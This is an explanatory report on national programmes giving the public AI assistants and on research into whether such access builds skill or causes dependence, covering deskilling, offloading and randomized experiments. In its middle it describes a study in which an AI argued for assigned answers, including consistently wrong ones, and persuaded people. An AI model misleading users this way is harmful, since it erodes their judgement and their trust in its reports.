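# Measuring whether mass public access to AI builds skill or breeds dependence

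## Mass access to AI and the question it raises

A general-purpose AI assistant takes a request in ordinary language and returns an answer, an essay, a translation, computer code or a worked solution. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot are similar. All of them run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train the models further to follow instructions. Newer versions also work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps on a computer with little supervision. A calculator takes over arithmetic and a spell-checker takes over spelling, but an AI assistant can do some part of almost any written or numerical task, including those that schools and employers set to build people's skills.

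OpenAI said at a press briefing that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026 and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The company had counted a little over 900 million weekly users in late February, and CTV News reported that it announced more than 1 billion active users at the end of July.

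The December subscriber total combines consumer and business plans, while the 50 million that OpenAI reported in February covered only consumers, so the number of subscribers has grown a lot but has not necessarily doubled. OpenAI has not said whether the December total includes education accounts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* draws on OpenAI's own research to explain that the user count can include someone with several accounts or devices more than once. The 1.2 billion users reported in December would be about one in seven people alive if each were a separate person, so the real share is somewhat lower.

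Most users opened a free version on their own initiative, and roughly one in twelve weekly users pays. Governments can also buy citizens subscriptions to a premium version, which offers stronger models and higher usage limits, and school systems can issue accounts to pupils and teachers. "Mass public access" covers all of these. The government and school schemes have one advantage over ordinary consumer use for measuring effects, because a public body knows who got access and when.

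### National programmes in late 2026

Malta has come closest to offering a premium AI assistant to a whole population. On 16 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) and the Maltese government announced a partnership to bring ChatGPT Plus, the paid consumer version, to all citizens through a programme called *AI għal Kulħadd*, "AI for All". To qualify, residents aged 14 or over must sign in with a national digital identity and complete an online AI literacy course from the University of Malta, which takes about two hours in Maltese or English, according to Thian in *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*. The material is split into three short courses, on the fundamentals of AI, AI in everyday life and AI in learning, with assessment questions. Anyone who completes all three can choose a free year of either ChatGPT Plus or a Microsoft 365 subscription with the Copilot assistant.

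Malta's economy minister, Silvio Schembri, told parliament that after seven weeks more than 29,000 people had registered and 15,839 had finished and received a subscription (The Malta Independent, *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme*, 2026). By early November about 50,000 had applied and about 32,000 had completed the course, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. That is a large number for a country of a little over half a million people, but those who completed the course selected themselves twice, first by applying and then by finishing.

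In the same parliamentary answer, Schembri refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI, saying it contains commercially sensitive information, but offered to let Darren Carabott, the opposition member who had asked for it, read it in confidence. The answer did not include the price or either side's obligations, so the public cannot check whether the contract requires anyone to find out how the subscriptions affect the people who hold them.

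Estonia provides access to AI through its schools. Its programme, AI Leap (*TI-Hüpe* in Estonian), is a partnership between the state and private companies that began in upper secondary schools in the autumn of 2025. AI Leap planned to cover 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 4,700 teachers in the first phase. OpenAI (2026) reports that ChatGPT Edu, the version it sells to schools and universities, had reached over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers by May 2026. The plan for the autumn of 2026 was to add 10,000 new tenth-graders, 28,000 vocational students and 2,000 vocational teachers.

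The programme expanded unevenly in the 2026/27 school year. On the first day of the year, Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reported that it was moving into vocational schools and basic schools, which teach the nine grades before upper secondary. Basic-school pupils do not get the programme's learning application yet. The programme is training their teachers instead, which some Estonians regard as mere waiting. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, says that basic-school pupils already use AI on a massive scale. Vocational schools joined a year after the first schools, partly because the organisers were cautious and partly because vocational schools had only recently moved to four-year courses with far more general subjects.

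AI Leap also paid for an outside risk assessment, which the Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu carried out from January to June 2026. The centre identified twelve risks, which AI Leap lists on its website. They include unreliable assessment, a weaker relationship between teacher and student, data breaches, and dependence of the state budget on a foreign supplier's prices. The risk most relevant to this report is that the application does too little for students' general competences and all-round development. The assessors compiled the list by analysing documents and interviewing people involved in the programme, so it is an informed judgement about what could go wrong, not evidence of what has happened to any student.

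Estonia also belongs to Education for Countries, a programme that OpenAI launched at Davos in early 2026. The other members of the first cohort are Greece, the Italian conference of university rectors (CRUI), Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Singapore joined in May, when OpenAI said it would name another cohort later in the year. The programme combines teacher training, research on learning outcomes and access to OpenAI's tools, but countries use it very differently. Kazakhstan has put ChatGPT Edu into all twenty of its regions and trained more than 84,000 educators. In Jordan, over a million students have used an AI education assistant called Siraj. For Greece, OpenAI reported a programme for start-up companies.

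Other governments are also offering access to AI. In July 2026, Malaysian prime minister Anwar Ibrahim promoted free subscriptions to AI software for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, The Star reported in *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026).

### Two hopes and two fears

In education, people hope AI can give every pupil a tutor. Most families cannot afford individual teaching, whereas an assistant can explain the same step in several ways, at any hour and as often as a pupil needs. They also fear that pupils will use it to avoid learning. A team under Tim Fütterer at the University of Tübingen sees promise in personalised teaching but finds that many young people have so far used AI mainly to get information fast or to finish their homework. The team separates two kinds of harm. People may lose skills when they hand over the tasks that exercised them, and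 they may never develop some basic skills at all. The second would be harder to notice, because a pupil who never learned to structure an argument has no earlier, better essays to compare with the new ones.

At work, people hope that AI will raise their earnings by helping them get more done or take on work that used to be out of reach. They fear that employers will need fewer people. Linnar Viik, who initiated AI Leap, said on an early version of its website that people who use AI better, not AI itself, will take the jobs of the future. That is a reason to give everyone access early, but it assumes that skill in using AI will stay scarce enough for employers to pay for it, which could prove wrong. If assistants become so easy to use that anybody gets a good result, or so capable that they need no user for a given job, practice with them won't protect anyone's wages.

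The hopes and the fears can both come true. The same AI assistant can tutor some pupils in a class and do the homework of others, and a firm can pay its remaining staff more while hiring fewer beginners. The useful question is therefore how large each effect is, and for whom.

### Why enthusiasm and rising use do not settle it

In its May report on Education for Countries, OpenAI listed "concrete signals of positive impact". In Kazakhstan, nine in ten educators who answered a survey found ChatGPT Edu helpful in their jobs. Some 44,000 educators used it during its first month there, making 1.5 million requests, or about 34 each. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten educators in an early university survey reported higher productivity and a saving of around five hours a week. These figures are good evidence that teachers want the tool and keep using it, and saving five hours a week would be a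 real benefit if it held up. But the figures mostly reflect what users believe about their own work, and none of them measures what pupils know. OpenAI is working with AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford University to study how AI affects learning among the Estonian students, and has committed to publishing the findings.

Growth in the number of users is even less informative. Suppose one pupil asks the assistant to explain a method and then solves ten problems alone, while another pastes in the ten problems and copies out the answers. Each counts as one weekly user. Use would rise if assistants were making people more capable, because people return to what helps them. It would also rise if assistants were making people dependent (doing worse than before when the tool is missing or wrong), because they would need it more often. Growth in use therefore can't show which of these is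 happening.

A further complication is that many of the people the national programmes reach already use AI. In Estonia, 90% of upper secondary students had used AI for learning by the start of 2024, more than a year before AI Leap, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). Teachers were much slower to adopt it, and ten months later 47% said they had never used it in their work. In Malta, more than 91% of surveyed students now use AI every week, as Illum's *Aktar minn 91% tal-istudenti jużaw l-intelliġenza artifiċjali kull ġimgħa* reported, while almost 80% of further education institutions have no formal rules on it. In such places, a state programme changes the quality of the tool and the guidance on using it far more than it changes whether people use AI.

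### What an experiment adds

None of these figures include a comparison with how the same people would have done without access to AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but a randomized experiment can estimate it. In a hypothetical experiment with 200 pupils, a researcher tosses a coin for each pupil, so that about 100 get an AI assistant for a term and about 100, the control group, do not. At the end of the term, all the pupils take the same test without AI. If the control group averages 60 points out of 100 and the group that had the assistant averages 57, the estimated effect of access is a loss of 3 points.

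A coin flip decides which pupils get the assistant, so that they don't choose for themselves. Half of them might be keen and average 65 without it, while the other half would average 55. If pupils could choose, the keen half might take the assistant. If it then lowered their average by 3 points, to 62, a naive comparison would still show a gain of 7 points from a tool that did harm. A coin flip spreads keen pupils, strong readers and children with helpful parents about evenly over the two groups, along with traits that no researcher thought of measuring.

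Whether 3 points is a lot depends on the test, so researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far scores typically fall from the average. If the SD is 15 points and scores follow the usual bell shape, about two-thirds of pupils in the control group score between 45 and 75. A loss of 3 points is then 3/15, or 0.2 SD. The same calculation works on a test scored out of 800, so studies that use different tests can report their results on one scale.

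The coin could still, by chance, have put a few more strong pupils in one group than in the other. The margin of error measures how much this could matter. With 100 pupils in each group and an SD of 15, the 95% margin that most studies use is about 4 points either way. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and drew such a range around each result, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true effect. Here the observed loss of 3 points has a range from a loss of 7 to a gain of 1, so the experiment does not rule out that the assistant had no effect. With four times as many pupils, the margin would halve to about 2 points, and the same loss would be hard to attribute to chance.

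The margin accounts only for chance in the draw. If most of the control group used a free assistant at home all term, as the Estonian and Maltese surveys suggest many would, the 3 points would measure the effect of adding an official account to the AI pupils already have. The effect of AI compared with no AI could be larger or smaller.

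## Skill, assisted performance and dependence

The 200 pupils in the coin-toss experiment took their final test without AI. If those who had the assistant had kept it for the test, they would probably have scored much higher, but their scores would have measured assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task while AI is available. The test without AI measured unassisted skill, which is how well the same person does that task, or a related one, when AI is unavailable. People who argue about whether AI makes us more capable often have different measures in mind.

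### Five scores for one person

Suppose a worker writes reports that are marked out of 100. Before she gets an AI assistant, she scores 60. A year later, she scores 90 with the assistant and 55 alone. A complete set of measurements would contain four scores, with and without AI at the start and end of the year. The score she would now get alone if she had never had AI matters more than any of these, but nobody can measure it directly. The best available estimate comes from similar workers who went without AI, whose scores rose from 60 to 68 over the year.

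| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | not tested | 90 |
| Alone | 60 | 55 |
| Alone, had she never had AI | 60 | about 68 |

Her assisted gain is 90 − 60 = 30 points. Her apparent skill loss is 60 − 55 = 5 points, but her true loss is 68 − 55 = 13, because ordinary practice would have raised her score to 68. The 13 points are the 5 she lost plus the 8 that her colleagues gained and she did not. An employer who reads only the finished reports sees the 30-point gain but not the loss.

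The 30-point gain needs correcting too, because she would have reached 68 anyway, so AI has improved her reports by 22 points. The table's empty cell, her score with AI on the first day, also matters. If that score had been 85, she would have gained only 5 points over the year. If it had been 70, she would have gained 20, perhaps partly from learning to use the assistant well and partly from improvements in the assistant itself.

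Without the fifth score, from people who didn't use AI, even the direction of the measured effect can be wrong. If a pupil using AI improves from 60 to 64 while classmates without it reach 68, AI may have slowed the pupil's learning. In a trade where everyone's skill is declining, a fall from 60 to 55 could mean that AI helped, if people without it fell further. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that people became less accurate at telling true from false information unaided over four weeks of using AI, but it had no comparison group without AI, so the decline may have had another cause.

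Whether AI appears to build skill can depend on the comparison group. In a hypothetical example from Trattner's *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), some people practise checking whether claims are true with AI, some practise without it, and some do something unrelated. When they later check new claims without AI, both practice groups get 70% right and the third group gets 60%. The group that practised with AI therefore scores the same as the group that practised without it, and 10 percentage points higher than the group that didn't practise.

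The right comparison for a worker whose job already included writing reports is with colleagues who kept writing them without AI. A shopkeeper who would never otherwise have written code should be compared with people who do not write code, and any unassisted skill the shopkeeper picks up is a gain. A national programme reaches both kinds of people, so its average effect can hide a loss for some and a gain for others.

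### Reliance, dependence and three kinds of skill failure

Reliance means using AI for a task, whether or not the user loses any skill. Dependence means that using AI has weakened a person's unassisted skill or persistence (the willingness to keep working at a hard problem alone), and that this loss leaves them worse off when the AI is missing or wrong. The worker's 13-point loss counts as dependence if she will sometimes have to write a report alone or spot a mistake in one.

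The gap between her two scores today, 90 − 55 = 35, does not measure dependence. Trattner calls such a gap the "tool-removal cost" and warns that, despite the name, it does not measure lost skill. A newcomer who scores 55 alone and 90 with AI on the first morning has the same gap but has lost no skill. The gap also widens whenever the AI company releases a better model, even if the user's own skill does not change.

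Deskilling is losing a skill one already had because AI has taken over the practice that maintained it. It accounts for 5 of the worker's 13 points. The other 8 come from failing to acquire skill in the first place, which medical writers often call never-skilling. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call it "upskilling inhibition" and explain how it could arise. Trainee doctors become experts by taking on harder and harder cases under supervision, and if an AI supplies the answers, they no longer work through the cases that would have taught them.

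Beginners have no earlier score to compare against, so never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill, can be detected only by comparing beginners who had AI with beginners who did not. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) note in *AI as Teammate* that there is not yet direct evidence of never-skilling in trainee doctors, while at least one clinical study, of doctors who perform colonoscopies, has found evidence of deskilling. This difference may reflect how easy each is to detect more than how common each is.

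Users can also learn to trust an AI's wrong answers and repeat the errors when they work alone, which doctors call mis-skilling. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave people a simulated medical task with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. People kept making the same mistakes once they no longer had the AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), by the same two psychologists, tested whether a warning could prevent this. Participants judged whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones, which people do well without help. Warning them that AI can be wrong reduced the inherited errors, but people who had both the AI and the warning still made more mistakes than people who had worked alone throughout.

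*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a similar effect in a task where people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy. Participants switched their answer in about a third of the cases where a biased AI disagreed with them, and working with it made their own judgements more biased. Errors that people pick up from an AI can affect only part of a skill, so an ordinary test may miss them. To find them, researchers have to ask the kinds of question that the AI got wrong.

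### Performance is a poor guide to learning

Psychologists faced a version of this measurement problem long before AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a change in what a person knows or can do that persists after a delay and carries over to new situations. It defines performance as what an instructor can observe during practice or just after it. The paper reviews decades of experiments in which learning and performance diverged, sometimes moving in opposite directions.

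In a 1968 experiment, people practised following a target with a joystick, some with help quite similar to AI assistance: another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better during training and on the first tests. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had kept no more of the skill than people who had only watched. The same reversal occurs with reading. Students who read a passage twice remembered more of it after five minutes than students who read it once and then tried to recall it. After two days, and after a week, the students who had tried to recall it remembered more.

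The usual explanation is that people build skill by retrieving facts, choosing methods and correcting mistakes themselves. Robert Bjork calls such challenges "desirable difficulties". An assistant that removes them would improve the essay a student writes today and weaken the student's later writing. However, the difficulties are desirable only if the learner can overcome them. A pupil who gets stuck on the first line of a proof and gives up learns little, and a hint at that point could raise both performance and learning. Most of the evidence comes from studies of simple movements, word lists and short texts, without AI. It gives good reason to expect harm from some uses of AI, but does not show how large the harm is.

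Learners are bad at judging how well they are learning. In a study for the British Postal Service, workers who spread out their practice on a new keyboard task retained the skill better than those who crammed, but they were less satisfied with their training because they felt they were falling behind. In a survey of students, 93% picked cramming over spaced study as the better way to learn. When pupils and teachers say in surveys that AI helps them learn, they may therefore be describing how smoothly the work went.

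A poor result on the day the AI is taken away may also overstate the loss of skill. Soderstrom and Bjork distinguish how well a memory is embedded (its storage strength) from how easily it comes to mind at a given moment (its retrieval strength). In the theory Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992, storage strength never declines. The worker who slipped from 60 to 55 may have lost only retrieval strength, which a few weeks of practice could restore. The examiner would have to let her practise and test her again to find out.

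Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, take a much darker view. They model a person's capability H, on a scale from 0 to 1, together with the share D of tasks the person hands over:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, which requires practice and grows with the skill a person already has. The second is forgetting, which grows with delegation. Since ε is only 0.01, someone whose skill has fallen to nearly zero learns very slowly, and Park and colleagues conclude that the loss is close to irreversible. But the equation treats this person the same as a beginner, and someone who starts at zero and stops using AI altogether reaches half of full capability in about 4.6/α, where 1/α is the model's basic learning time. The model therefore predicts slow recovery rather than near-permanent loss. It also leaves out storage strength, the main reason to expect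 a lapsed expert to recover faster than a novice learns.

### Using a skill and forming one

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Aysa Fan of the University of Illinois applies the distinction between performance and learning to AI. Fan separates people using a skill they largely have already, the "stock" of skill, from people still forming one. The classification applies to a person in a particular field at a particular time. An experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar software library is forming a skill, while a student may be using one they already have.

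The evidence on AI can seem contradictory partly because records of how people use assistants come mostly from skilled workers and contain tasks and outputs, while experiments on learning mostly involve students and measure what they can do afterwards without the tool. Reports that AI improves professionals' output and harms students' exam results can therefore both be accurate. Fan concludes only that nobody has shown that AI is eroding skills across whole populations, and that nobody could detect such erosion from the records now available. Fan proposes a study that would link students' usage records to their results on tests taken without AI.

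Fan also separates the interface a person receives from the thinking the person does. An interface can give finished answers, offer hints, or comment on or grade the user's own attempt, but it does not determine how much the user thinks. A pupil with a hints-only tutor may keep asking until the hints add up to the answer, while a pupil who gets a full solution may check every line and find an error. Fan divides the thinking into planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting, any of which the person or the AI can do.

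In Fan's notation, unassisted skill is K₀ at the start and K₁ after a period of use, and the change is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. For the worker ΔK is −5, and for her colleagues without AI it is +8. The effect of AI is the difference between these changes, −13, the same true loss as before. A randomized experiment can estimate such an effect for an interface because researchers can assign interfaces at random, but they cannot randomly assign how hard a person thinks.

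Of the trials that Fan reviews, three randomized the interface, but none randomized how actively participants thought while using it. The evidence for the popular advice that AI is harmless if used actively is therefore weaker than it seems, because the people who chose to ask for explanations may have been better or keener learners from the start. Similarly, a ministry can give every school account a tutor that offers hints first, but it cannot decide how pupils will use the hints.

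### Four hard cases

Most people who use a calculator have become slower at long division, which is deskilling, or never got good at it, which is a failure to acquire the skill. Neither is really dependence, because a calculator is almost always available and almost never wrong, so its users are rarely worse off. Park and colleagues also put calculators in the safe region of their model. Their evidence is that average mathematics scores on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, fell by only 5.6% over two decades. This is weak evidence about calculators, because schools were using them long before the series began in 2003.

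The calculator is an imperfect precedent for AI because it left the harder thinking to the person. Schools responded by teaching more of what calculators could not do. Fan points out that students now hand over the harder thinking as well, and that in the largest set of student conversations they delegated creating and analysing most. Aniket Kittur of Carnegie Mellon University also notes in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that earlier computational tools did not approximate high-level human thought.

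It is hard to tell whether satellite navigation weakens spatial memory. Park and colleagues cite a study in which heavier users showed a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, with a correlation of −0.68. The devices may have caused the decline, or people whose sense of direction was already fading may have used them more. Even if the devices are to blame, the harm is usually small, since a driver whose phone dies in a strange town can ask for directions. Other drivers never learn the streets of a new city in the first place, so they fail to acquire a skill rather than lose one, and they may not miss it.

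An airline pilot can go for years without needing a particular manual skill and then need it within seconds. Trattner cites research that found pilots' seldom-practised flying skills had deteriorated, especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures. Park and colleagues report that 38–44% of pilots failed basic situational awareness tasks in simulators. They model the lower figure as a 38% loss of capability, which confuses the share of pilots who fail with how much skill each has lost. Pilots' dependence on automation is real, but an average score is a bad measure of it, since a pilot who performs excellently on 999 flights may be helpless on the thousandth. It is more sensible to test pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off.

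The definitions are most likely to be unfair to people with disabilities who use AI permanently. A blind man who uses an AI assistant to read printed letters may score 95 with it and 0 without it, and he is in trouble whenever the service fails. But he would also have scored 0 if he had never had AI, so it has caused no loss, and under the definition he is reliant on it but not dependent.

The fifth score also avoids attributing declines to AI when they have other causes. Suppose a woman with a progressive illness uses AI for a year, and her score without it falls from 60 to 40. If people with the same illness who don't use AI decline by the same amount, none of her loss is due to AI. For people like her, a test without AI measures the wrong thing, and a secure supply of the tool matters more than independence from it. This changes if AI replaces teaching that would have worked, for example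 if a school gives a dyslexic child software that reads aloud and then stops teaching the child to read.

### The argument that the tool will always be there

A common reply to all of this is that lost skill does not matter, because people will always have the tool. The reply has four premises:

1. AI will be available whenever the person needs to do the task.
2. It will do the task reliably.
3. People without the skill can still catch the errors it makes.
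4. The skill has no value apart from the results it produces.

If all four conditions hold for a skill, losing it does no harm. They plausibly hold for some skills. Tsim and colleagues repeat an example from other medical writers, that surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to do certain operations without it and do not need to. Samir Grover, a physician who writes a newsletter, calls it inefficient to insist on manual performance where a safe, regulated and automated solution exists.

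The worker can still benefit overall if the assistant is sometimes unavailable. If it is missing for a share p of her reports, she averages 90 − 35p, compared with the 68 she would have reached without AI. The two are equal when p = 22/35, so the assistant would have to be missing for more than about 63% of her reports before she was worse off overall. This assumes that every task matters equally, which is roughly true of office work but not of flying a plane.

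Prices and contracts are a more serious worry than brief outages. Malta's free subscriptions last for a year, and the Estonian assessors listed a foreign supplier's prices among the risks. Defenders of the argument can answer that several companies sell similar assistants, that some models run on a person's own computer, and that people depend on electricity without learning to live without it. But society keeps generators and engineers in reserve in case the electricity fails. A colleague can step in when one surgeon lacks an old skill, but nobody could if everyone gave up the skill in the same decade. Natali and colleagues call this danger system fragility.

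The premise that AI is reliable is often stronger than critics allow, because AI should be compared with what the person would have done alone, not with perfection. The worker's 90 already includes the effect of any errors the AI made. Clinical AI now matches or exceeds doctors on some diagnostic tests, but *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) cites randomized studies in which strong models did not necessarily improve doctors' decisions when used as support. A correct answer may not help a user who asked the wrong question or left out a symptom. As assistants improve, their users also get less practice at noticing the errors that remain.

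Whether people without a skill can catch an AI's errors depends on the task. Anyone can see that a program has crashed or that a route has led to a locked gate, but few can spot a wrong dose or a misread contract. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. Without feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%.

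In a trial run of that study's questions, students choosing between two options got 47% right, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant against. This is fairly realistic, since people usually ask AI about things they do not know. The effect of feedback also supports a weaker version of the premise, which is that people can learn when not to trust a tool if they soon find out whether its answer was right, even if they could not have found the error themselves. With much medical, legal and personal advice, that feedback comes late or not at all.

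One possible reason for people to keep their skills is to be able to supervise AI. An Association of American Medical Colleges article quotes an expert who expects doctors to be valued less for knowing facts than for being able to challenge an AI's output and override it. But skill makes it possible to catch an error without ensuring that anyone will. Participants in Vicente and Matute's cell-counting experiments had the skill to spot the AI's errors and followed it anyway. A hospital or employer that relies on human checking therefore has to test the checking itself, for example by planting mistakes.

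Replacing the human checker with another AI may work for some tasks, but the argument then depends more on its premise about reliability, because two systems that learned from similar text may make the same mistake.

The last premise, that a skill is worth only its results, is partly a matter of taste. Some people want to write their own letters, or to understand the case they are making, even if a machine could do it better, while others are glad to be rid of the chore. An adult who has had a skill can judge for herself whether it is worth keeping. Natali and colleagues report the optimists' view that AI, like the stethoscope, will change which skills doctors need without making them less skilled. The time people save could also go into learning something they care about more.

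Skills also help people learn other skills, a benefit that does not show in the results of the first skill alone. A pupil who cannot estimate that 19 × 21 is about 400 will struggle to notice that an algebraic answer is absurd, even with a calculator. The worker might never need to write an unassisted report again, but practice at writing reports may be how she learned to judge whether one is any good. For children this counts heavily against the premise, since they cannot yet know which skills they will want later, and it is hard to decide sensibly on their behalf to skip the basic ones.

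## Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading means handing part of the thinking in a task to an outside aid. It is the explanation researchers most often propose for how AI could make people dependent. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as a physical action that changes how much information a person has to process, so that a task takes less mental effort. People offload when they tilt their head to look at a rotated picture or set a phone reminder for an appointment. A worker who asks an AI assistant to draft a report offloads more, since typing one sentence spares her most of the remembering, planning and phrasing.

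People often offload more than they need to, according to *Get the unbalance right*, and they do it more if someone has previously allowed it. People with lower ability or less confidence in their own performance also tend to offload more. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* reviews experiments in which people offloaded more when a tool was fast and took few steps to use. AI assistants are fast, take one step to use and accept almost any task, so this research would predict heavy use, especially among people with the weakest skills.

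### How offloading could weaken a skill

When people get a finished draft from AI, they don't have to recall the facts and methods themselves, and that recall builds skill. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) cites considerable evidence that people who can save information to a computer while learning it are less likely to remember it later, partly because they make less effort. The "Google effect" is the finding that people remember a fact less well if they expect to find it online. *Outsourcing cognition* summarizes later replications, which found that people tend to remember where a fact is stored rather than the fact itself. This can be sensible as long as the stored information stays available.

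Cash and colleagues also describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun, in which people learned about a topic with either Google search or an AI, then wrote advice to a friend without using either tool. Those who had used AI spent less time learning, learned less and wrote shorter, less helpful advice. Google users had to open pages and combine what they found, whereas the AI combined the information for its users.

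Offloading also removes chances to make and correct mistakes. Someone who drafts a report alone writes a weak paragraph, notices the problem and tries another structure. Doing this also teaches her which parts of the subject she understands, and she learns much less about that from reading a fluent draft. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. Since less confident people offload more, poor self-knowledge could lead to still more offloading.

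Even without forgetting anything, a person could become less willing to put up with difficulty. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who are used to getting answers in seconds come to expect tasks to take less time. Unaided work then feels harder, so they hand more of it to AI, which shifts their expectations further.

A chess training study gives some support for this. Students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked completed 24% fewer training games than students whose help was controlled by the training system, INSEAD Knowledge reported, and many said that clicking the help button made training less rewarding. Help hurt learning when it replaced struggle on problems of suitable difficulty but made little difference on trivial or far too difficult ones, as the theory of desirable difficulties predicts. Students told the researchers they knew that too much help would hurt their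 learning but clicked anyway, and they were still behind weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

All of these routes lead to the loss of particular skills. Cash and colleagues think that basic abilities, such as working memory and attention, are less at risk, because decades of attempts to train them have mostly improved performance only on the trained task. Missing some practice may therefore do little to lower these abilities. The argument is weaker for children, since schooling does seem to raise basic abilities modestly, and nobody has yet studied how years of offloading to AI affect children.

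### When handing over work helps

People have limited attention, so handing over one part of a task can leave more for another. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* describes an experiment in which people who could save a list of words to a computer had less trouble learning a new list, because the old words interfered less. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that reminders can cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more in experiments. A worker who lets an assistant format her tables may have more attention left for the argument of her report. This builds her skill only if she spends that attention on the argument instead of finishing earlier.

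An assistant can also give worked examples to a beginner who would otherwise be stuck. Cash and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people who use AI for feedback, or treat its output as a model to imitate, can do better later even without it. They note that a student with a maths problem might submit the AI's answer, check its solution, ask it to explain, or ask only how to approach the problem. These uses require very different amounts of thinking, so the average effect of giving people an assistant depends heavily on which one most people choose.

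### Three experiments that took the assistant away

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of brief AI use on 1,222 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. They randomly chose which participants would have an AI assistant.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which increased from one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, to three. For the first 12 problems, 191 of them had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the window disappeared without warning, and they did the last three problems alone. The other 163 people worked alone throughout. Anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct one. Everyone could skip problems without losing pay, because pay did not depend on correct answers, so Liu and colleagues treat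 skipping as a measure of persistence.

The people with the assistant solved more problems and skipped fewer while they had it. On the last three problems, they solved fewer and skipped more than the other group, and the same reversal occurred in the two later experiments.

| Test without AI | People analysed | Solved: had AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
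| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row almost certainly overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. People with the assistant who could not do fractions passed the second filter by copying its answers, while similar people without it failed. The two filters removed 6 of the 191 people with AI but 41 of the 163 without. The study therefore compared an almost complete AI group with a control group that had lost many of its weakest members.

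Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 667 people to address this problem. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. They lost 41 people from each group. They also gave the control group a side panel with worked solutions and removed it at the same time as the assistant, so that both groups saw their screen change. The gap in problems solved fell from 16 percentage points to 6, or 0.19 SD, with a 95% range from 0.03 to 0.36. People who had used AI solved an average of 2.13 out of three problems, and the others solved 2.31. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance.

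The experiment with a pretest therefore gives better evidence than the first, and it shows a small but probably real loss after about ten minutes of use. The loss remained when Liu and colleagues included only people who had solved all three pretest problems. In that group, people who had previously used AI scored 78%, compared with 85% for those who had not.

It is less clear that anyone lost a skill they had before. The control group practised 11 problems without help just before the test, which probably improved their scores, since many adults are rusty at fractions. One of the three test problems was also identical to a practice problem, which favoured people who had worked it out themselves. Much of the gap could therefore come from the control group improving rather than the AI group getting worse. A group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated would have shown how much of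 the gap came from practice.

Missed practice is a less likely explanation in the reading experiment. In it, 201 people answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, similar to those in the SAT, an American college admission test. They answered one question alone, five with or without AI, and then three without it. Five questions are unlikely to teach an adult much about reading, yet the group that had used AI did 13 points worse afterwards. It also skipped 8% of the questions, against 1% in the other group. Skips included any answer given in under five seconds, which is too fast to have read the texts. The higher skip rate suggests that the AI group was trying less hard. With 168 people, the range for the effect is wide, from 0.11 to 0.73 SD, so the true effect could be about as small as in the second fraction experiment.

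### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the 308 people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. Of these, 189 said they had used it mainly to get answers, 82 to get hints or clarifications, and 37 not at all. On the final problems, those who had asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group, which solved 77% and skipped 7%.

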